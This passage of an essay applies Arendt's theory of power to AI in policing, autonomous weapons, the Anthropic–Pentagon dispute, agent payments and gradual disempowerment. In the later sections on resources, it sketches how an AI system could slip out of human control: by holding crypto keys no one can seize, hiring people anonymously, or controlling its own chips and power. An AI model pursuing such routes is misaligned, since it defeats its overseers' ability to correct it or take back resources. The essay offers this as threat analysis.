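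The protests against COVID-19 lockdowns in November 2022 fit both findings. Crowds gathered in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities in full view of the cameras. Police then traced many of the participants, reportedly with the help of phone data and facial recognition. The technology made people easier to find, but officers still visited or detained them in person.

### Weapons and policing in 2026

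Since 1980 American warships have carried the Phalanx gun, which can detect and shoot at incoming missiles without a person approving each burst. Letting a machine choose which people to attack is a harder step. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say that armed drones able to strike targets independently have already appeared in a few conflict zones, but not on a wide scale.

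A weapon without a crew on board can still need many helpers. US Air Force officials estimated in the early 2010s that keeping one Predator drone on patrol around the clock took well over a hundred people, including pilots, mechanics and analysts. Small attack drones need far fewer. In Vietnam, the computer that scored hamlets for bombing replaced some analysts' judgement, but pilots still had to fly the missions.

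Police forces have automated detection and accusation much more than arrest. The table below lists some of the clearest cases, and its last column classifies each in Arendt's terms.

| Case | What the machine does | Whose refusal could still stop it | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed cameras | Measure speed and identify the car, often leading to a fine with little human checking | Clerks, courts and drivers who pay | Power in an institution's hands |
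| Live facial recognition in London | Compares passers-by with a watch list | Officers who decide whether to stop someone | Power in an institution's hands, with violence in reserve |
| Headscarf enforcement in Iran | Identifies cars whose occupants appear unveiled and sends the owners warnings | Officers who seize the cars | Mixture |
| The Dallas police robot of 2016 | Carried the bomb that killed a gunman | Officers who steered and detonated it | Mixture |
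| A drone that selects its own human target | Finds a person and attacks | The crew that launches it, its makers and suppliers | Violence |

A speed camera works because most drivers accept that there should be speed limits and pay their fines, even though it looks like enforcement by machine alone. If they all stopped paying, there would not be enough bailiffs to collect. The camera reduces the number of police officers needed, but enforcement still depends on the government's power.

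Iran's headscarf cameras have much less support. Since 2023 police have used them to identify women in cars, text the owners a warning and seize the car after repeated offences. Many women in Tehran have continued to appear unveiled. The threat is real, so this enforcement contains violence, but it needs enough officers to act on millions of messages, and machines can produce accusations much faster than a state can add officers.

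In Dallas, police officers operating a robot by remote control killed a man who had shot five officers dead. The killing was violence in Arendt's sense, and the robot was its implement. The police also had power, because courts, the city and most of the public supported them, so the case combined violence and power.

A drone that picks its own target comes closest to violence alone, but only at the moment of the strike. The army that sends it may have a whole nation behind it, as the army of a country resisting an invasion usually does. In that case the nation's support gives the army the power to wage the war, and the army uses violence to win it. Arendt's exception would apply only if one person could send such drones without anyone's help.

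### The talks in Geneva

For more than a decade, states have discussed at the United Nations whether armies may let machines choose targets. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member countries and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Secretary-General António Guterres wanted negotiations on a binding treaty to start by the end of 2026. Before a conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting these negotiations.

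The conference ended on 21 November without such a mandate. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises the *Guardian*'s report, says that more than 100 states had pushed for a new law and that Russia's objections prevented it. Countries agreed only "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks will continue until 2028. Activists also blamed the United States, according to ABC News, while Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement".

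In Arendt's terms, a treaty is a mutual promise that gives the states making it some control over the future. The consensus rule means that every military power would be bound by terms it had agreed to, but it also lets a single government keep a hundred others from promising anything together. The others could write a treaty elsewhere, as countries did when they banned landmines in 1997, but Russia and the United States never joined that ban.

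The phrase in Stanciuc's title points to a second problem, which resembles rule by Nobody. If a drone kills a family that nobody chose as a target, the commander can say that the software selected them, and the manufacturer can say that the commander launched it. Requiring a named officer to approve each target would settle whom to blame and keep at least one person in a position to refuse.

### When a supplier refuses

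The 2026 dispute between Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, and the Pentagon was about these uses. American defence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In the autumn of 2025 the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, asked the company to permit "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. The company said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI makes possible a kind of surveillance that was not foreseen when existing laws were written.

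On 24 February Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth called the concerns understandable, but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them and who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a risk to the military's supply chain, or might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply it. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company.

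Having several vendors matters for the same reason as having spare operators in the city square example. If five companies offer good enough models and the Pentagon needs one, all five must refuse before it has to do without one. Buying military AI from several providers, as Forethought advises, makes a secret loyalty less dangerous, but it also makes any one provider's open refusal easier to ignore. However, the threat to compel Anthropic suggests that Hegseth thought Claude was hard to replace, and officials kept negotiating for a contract after the ban.

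Anthropic's refusal also differed from that of a soldier, who knows what he is refusing to do. The company's refusal concerned the terms of future use, and it could not stop a particular operation. The district court found that Anthropic's limits were purely contractual, since the company could not enforce them technically and did not directly see what the department did with the model.

Two courts then reached different conclusions under different laws. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. The court noted that officials had given up their main argument, that Anthropic could access the model after delivery. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate exclusion 2–1. Defense News' *US appeals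 court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called that ruling a victory for Trump and the Pentagon.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes both sides of that ruling. The majority held that a company that shapes its model's behaviour through training can deny the military a function it wants, and that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The department could not avoid the problem by keeping an old version, because it needs new ones. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law covered sabotage and deception, but not a contractor openly enforcing limits on its product. Otherwise, she warned, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic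 made a similar argument when it asked the full court to rehear the case. The case was still open as of November, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely.

The majority was right that an army depends on a company's cooperation when its weapons run on a model the company keeps retraining. Earlier armies depended on their soldiers' cooperation in the same way. Arendt thought this kind of dependence meant that people who used violence still needed others' support, but the Pentagon treated it as a defect to remove. The Berkeley Guardsman's superiors had reacted similarly when they sent him to a psychiatrist.

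The Pentagon also has a good argument. Citizens elect the president and can vote him out, but they don't elect Anthropic's leaders. A company that could decide which wars a government fights would have control without legitimacy, and Amodei himself said that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. The argument is strongest against a company that interferes in particular operations, and weaker against one that, like Anthropic, declines to sell a product for two purposes and offers to help the customer move to a competitor.

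No one used weapons in this dispute, so none of it was violence. The government exercised institutional power by issuing orders that dozens of agencies carried out, and it used that power partly to isolate a company that had refused. Anthropic had control over a product, which rested on contract law and the quality of its model. If the Pentagon had used Claude to select and kill people, that would have been violence, whatever the contract's terms.

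According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the company's supporters in court included 149 former judges, a group of retired senior officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google, who signed in their personal capacities. The employees' brief is closer to what Arendt meant by power than the company's own refusal was. The Pentagon could turn to OpenAI or Google instead, but if enough of their employees declined to build what Anthropic had declined to permit, Hegseth would have fewer other vendors to choose from.

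## Money, computing capacity and other resources held by AI systems

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon partly because it had plenty of other customers. Money gives a company room to act, but Arendt left wealth off her list of terms. In a passage about weapons in *On Violence*, she calls it one of political science's oldest insights that "power cannot be measured in terms of wealth". She adds that too much wealth may erode power, and that this danger is greatest for republics.

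Arendt gives no evidence for the warning about republics, and it looks doubtful, since many of the world's richest countries are stable democracies. The claim about measurement is better supported, for example by the American defeat in Vietnam.

### Wealth, property and claims

In *The Human Condition*, Arendt distinguishes wealth from property. In the ancient world, property meant a place, the house and land that made the head of a family a member of the city. A city that expelled a citizen might pull down his house as well as seize his estate. Wealth is what people live on and can use up or exchange. A rich foreigner therefore had no property in this sense, while a poor citizen could have it.

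Roman slaves could have a fund called a *peculium*, which was sometimes large and even included other slaves. Legally, all of it belonged to the master, who could take it back. An AI agent that manages a bank balance is in a similar position. It may spend the money skilfully, but nobody recognises it as the owner, and a larger balance would not make it a member of any group.

Arendt's five terms are enough to cover the resources AI systems hold. Some of these are implements, such as trucks, chips and data centres, which work for whoever controls them. The rest are claims on other people. A bank deposit is useful because the bank will pay out, shops will take the money, and a court will step in if the bank refuses. Like any institution, these claims last only while people uphold them. Confederate banknotes were the same pieces of paper after the government collapsed in 1865, but they became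 worthless.

Computing capacity can be an implement, as it is for a firm that owns a data centre, or a claim on someone else's implement, as it is for a firm that rents servers. The owner of a data centre also relies on a grid operator to supply electricity and on police to keep out thieves, but its machines would keep running for at least a few hours if everyone stopped recognising its ownership.

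### Paying people to cooperate

Suppose three people are handing out leaflets about the rent strike. The first does it because she wants the strike to succeed. The second is a man the landlord pays twenty dollars an hour to hand out his side of the story. The third is a tenant ordered to help by one of the landlord's men with clubs. A passer-by would see all three doing the same thing, but they would stop for different reasons. The hired man goes home when the money runs out, and the threatened tenant stops when the man with the club leaves. The striker carries on until she changes her mind about the strike.

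Most jobs mix these motives. A nurse works for her wage and may also believe in her hospital. Payment can also come close to coercion, as Arendt recognised when she quoted the Athenian orator Demosthenes, who said that poverty makes free people do many slavish things. A man who takes a dangerous job because his family would otherwise go hungry is driven by what she later called the force of circumstances, not by violence, since nobody has threatened him.

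Arendt doesn't say in *On Violence* whether someone who buys cooperation has power. She comes closest to the question in a passage on markets in *The Human Condition*. She says there that people go to market for the goods, not for one another, and that a "power of exchange" (Adam Smith's phrase), which each trader acquired alone, holds the market together. A buyer with a great deal of it can get many people to do things for him, but he deals with each of them separately.

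On this view, the payer can use other people's strength. If they work together, he can also use their power while the pay lasts, but that power still belongs to them. In 1527, for example, the Emperor Charles V's unpaid soldiers in Italy mutinied, marched on Rome and sacked it without his orders.

But Arendt underrates what money can start. People whom a company hired one by one may learn to rely on each other and later strike together. A campaign can pay organisers to knock on doors, and some of the people who answer will later volunteer. In such cases money helps create power without being part of it, much as American bombing helped create the Viet Cong's power.

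Payment is especially important for AI systems because it would let them get human help without anyone's support. A removal firm that receives an email and a deposit has no reason to ask whether a person sent them. Even if 99 people in 100 would refuse a shady job, someone who can advertise it to a million people will still find three helpers. The refusals have no effect unless the people who refuse also act together, for example by getting the advertisement banned.

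### Whether an AI system can own anything

Under present law, only a legal person can own property. A legal person is either a human being or an organisation, such as a company, that the law treats as a person. No country appears to have given an AI system this status. Money in an account that an AI agent manages belongs to the person or firm that opened the account.

In March 2025, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the computer scientist Stephen Thaler, who had tried to register the copyright in a picture and had named his AI system as its author. The court held that an author must be human, partly because American law gives a new copyright to the author as property, and a machine cannot own property.

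Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws between 2022 and 2024 that rule out legal personhood for AI, and other states have considered similar bills. According to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025), the Ohio bill would bar AI systems from owning property, bearing liability, holding a leadership position in a business or marrying. The bill was still in committee in the Ohio House of Representatives in April 2026. The Missouri House of Representatives' *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* would also deny AI systems any form of legal personhood.

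These bills mostly confirm what courts would decide about ownership anyway. The Ohio bill's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, was more concerned with blame. According to Route Fifty's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025), he wanted courts to hold the human responsible, "not some machine that somebody hid behind", and his bill makes the user or developer answer for any harm. That is a sensible defence against rule by Nobody. But a law about ownership settles whose money it is, and somebody else may still be able to spend it.

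### An agent with its user's card

OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, handle errands for their users. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that a shop has cut the price of a television by $300 since its user bought one, and starts a refund request once she approves. OpenAI extended Dots to Plus subscribers on 2 December 2026 (Ortiz 2026, *Dots opens up*). It also gave those in the United States a payment feature called Wallet.

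According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*, a ChatGPT Wallet user adds a card once. Before each purchase, she checks the items and the total, then approves it with a face or fingerprint scan. The card network then issues a token that stands in for the card and has its own number, security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the shop receives the real card details.

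Here the agent holds only a permission, which depends on several parties. The user can decline the purchase or stop the task. The card network and her bank have to honour the token. The shop has to accept the order, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) acknowledges that websites may block agents by accident and that fraud systems may not recognise their purchases as legitimate.

Some companies deliberately block AI agents. Constantin reports that United Airlines will not let them book tickets and that Amazon stops them from buying on its site. In October, *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that large banks were keeping agents out of customers' accounts. The brokerage Charles Schwab did the same, according to *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* (Cohen, 2026). The clients had consented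 to the agents' logins, so an agent needs the support of the institution that keeps the account as well as the client's.

Users may not always have to approve each purchase. OpenAI expects them eventually to hand over purchases entirely, within limits on spending, category or time. Their support would then resemble the mandate the tenants gave their spokeswoman, and users would notice a bad purchase only afterwards. Even now, someone who approves twenty purchases a week may stop reading the requests, as most people in the Wharton experiments seem to have stopped checking answers.

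### A firm that agents run

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people from a partner company, Andon Labs, filled the shelves. The shop lost money, partly because Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost. Models have improved a great deal since then, so we can reasonably ask what would happen if one ran a larger business well.

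Suppose Ines owns a software company in which three hundred agents write the code, answer customers and pay the bills. She reads the accounts four times a year. The agents can spend the company's money because its bank follows instructions sent in its name, customers pay its invoices and courts enforce its contracts. As with the majority shareholder, these people support the law, not the agents. The agents benefit from that support because Ines authorised them.

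The owner of a business run by AI agents could withdraw her authorisation tomorrow. But if no human understands how the business works, switching off the agents might ruin it, so she would probably leave them running even if she disliked some of what they did. Many owners have depended on a long-serving manager in the same way. Unlike the agents, however, a manager can resign, give evidence in court and go to prison, and the prospect of prison gives him a reason to be careful.

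It might even be possible to remove Ines. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that under some American statutes a person could set up a limited liability company, bind it to follow a program's decisions and then withdraw, leaving the program in control of a company with no human members. But these statutes usually dissolve a company that has no members; Delaware's does so after ninety days by default, unless someone steps in. Even if the scheme worked, judges and registrars would still be keeping the company in existence, and a legislature could end it. Ohio's ban on AI systems in leadership positions seems aimed at such arrangements.

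### Funds that no single person can take back

With cryptocurrency, whoever has the secret key to an address can move the coins, and there is no bank that could freeze them. An AI system that had the only copy of a key would control money that no individual could take away from it. It would not legally own the coins, but that would make little practical difference.

Software has already handled money in roughly this way. Tornado Cash is a set of programs that mixes users' coins to hide where they came from. In 2020, its developers gave up their ability to change the main programs. The US Treasury imposed sanctions in 2022, but in November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that it had exceeded its authority, because the law covered property and nobody can own programs that nobody controls. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. The programs had kept running despite the sanctions,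 but the company behind one dollar-backed token had frozen the tokens held at the sanctioned addresses. The remaining coins were useful only to people who could still find someone to accept them.

In June 2016, a hacker took 3.6 million units of the currency ether from an investment fund called The DAO, and nobody had the means to seize them. After arguing for a month, most of the people who ran the Ethereum network switched to a new version of the shared record, in which the money went back to the investors. A minority refused on principle and kept the old record, which still exists as a separate currency. The episode fits Arendt's account of power well, because no single opponent could take the money from the hacker, but enough people acting together could.

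Computers would be harder to take back than money. If an AI system rents servers, the company that owns them can cut it off. If it has broken into them, the owners can unplug them once they notice. But a system that controlled its own chips and power supply, with machines to repair and defend them, would not depend on people recognizing its claim or failing to notice it. It would have strength and implements, and people could take the implements back only by acting together against it, possibly with violence. No AI system is known to have anything like this, and one that did would be using the robots Arendt feared for its own purposes.

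### When institutions stop needing people

AI could weaken people's position without any system holding resources of its own. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and states have served people tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions have needed people to work, pay taxes, serve in armies and obey most laws without compulsion. Kulveit and colleagues think we underrate this dependence because we have never seen what happens without it.

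A woman can buy a cup of coffee because she has money, and she usually has money because somebody needs her work. Growers and shippers therefore serve her wishes without anyone planning it. If AI systems did her work, and most other work, better and more cheaply, firms that kept their human staff would lose business to firms that didn't. Less money would go to workers, so their wishes would have less influence on what the economy produces. A government funded by taxes from AI companies would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, while the companies could spend some of their profits on changing the law. All of this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted.

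People might grow richer, perhaps on a basic income from the state, while losing their say in how the economy develops. In a worse version, AI companies outbid people for land and energy until they struggle to afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues also mention AI systems that "effectively own themselves", but their argument would hold even if every system had a human owner.

Arendt would describe much of this differently, because for her power comes from people acting together, whether or not anyone needs them. The coffee drinker's influence as a consumer was never power in this sense, since she exercised it alone. If a million people lost their jobs but kept their associations, their habit of meeting and their trust in one another, they would, by Arendt's definition, have as much power as before.

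Citizens' refusal to cooperate could lose its effect if AI companies paid most of the taxes. Suppose a government gets 80 of every 100 dollars of revenue from taxes on wages and household spending. If half the population refuses to pay, it loses 40 dollars. If households later supply only 10 dollars in 100, the same refusal costs the government 5 dollars. The protesters are just as united, but the government can wait them out. A strike at a port that no longer needs dockers fails for the same reason.

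Arendt says that institutions decay when people stop upholding them, which assumes that the institutions cannot run without those people. She saw that robot soldiers would let rulers use violence without popular support, but she did not consider that machines might also replace clerks, taxpayers and dockers. As an example of what might follow, Kulveit and colleagues point to the many Indigenous cultures in North America that are in some ways livelier than ever, with new art and closer ties between tribes, but have little influence over the states around them.

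Arendt could reply that people acting together can do more than refuse. They can also found towns, schools and new republics. That is true, but founders need land, food and energy, and in the worse scenario they could not afford them. Arendt's distinction between wealth and property is more useful here. A basic income is wealth, and whoever pays it can reduce it. A house and a field are property, and they give a family some independence when it quarrels with the government, though courts must still uphold its title to them.

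A good objection to *Gradual Disempowerment* is that being needed does not by itself give people influence. Ancient cities depended on slaves and gave them no say. Arendt remarks on the absence of serious slave rebellions in ancient and modern times. She overlooked Haiti, where slaves rose in 1791 and had founded a state by 1804. But Haiti supports her wider point, because French planters had needed the slaves' labour for generations, and the slaves gained power over their own lives only when they organised. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that being needed guarantees people a minimum of care, because a planter has to keep his workers alive. However, conditions in Haiti were so deadly that the planters relied on buying new slaves from Africa, so that minimum can be very low.

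People whom no employer or army needs can also win. In April 1977, about 150 disabled people and their supporters occupied a federal building in San Francisco for more than three weeks to demand that the government enforce a law against discrimination. Officials did not depend on their labour. The protesters won partly because allies brought them food and the government cared how it looked to voters. The case offers limited comfort, because the government still needed those voters.

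Oil-rich countries are the nearest thing to a test of what happens to democracy when a government needs less from its citizens, because oil revenue lets it tax them lightly. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods and found no such effect. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that established institutions can survive a government's reduced need for tax. But oil states still need soldiers, teachers and nurses, while the argument about AI concerns a state that could do without all of them.

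*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Progress since early 2025 has made this more plausible, at least for work done on a computer. It is less plausible for nursing, plumbing and other physical work, and people in those jobs could still strike on everyone else's behalf.

The argument also relies on competition, since firms and governments that resist automation fall behind those that don't. This competition is a force in Arendt's sense, and an agreement can interrupt it. Countries could jointly tax AI profits and guarantee citizens a share, or reserve certain offices for humans. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would notice the problem and coordinate in time. In their simplified model, wages rise at first because machines make the remaining workers more productive, then collapse before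 machines can do every job. If the model is right, people will have the most leverage for such an agreement while their pay is still rising, when few are likely to be worried.
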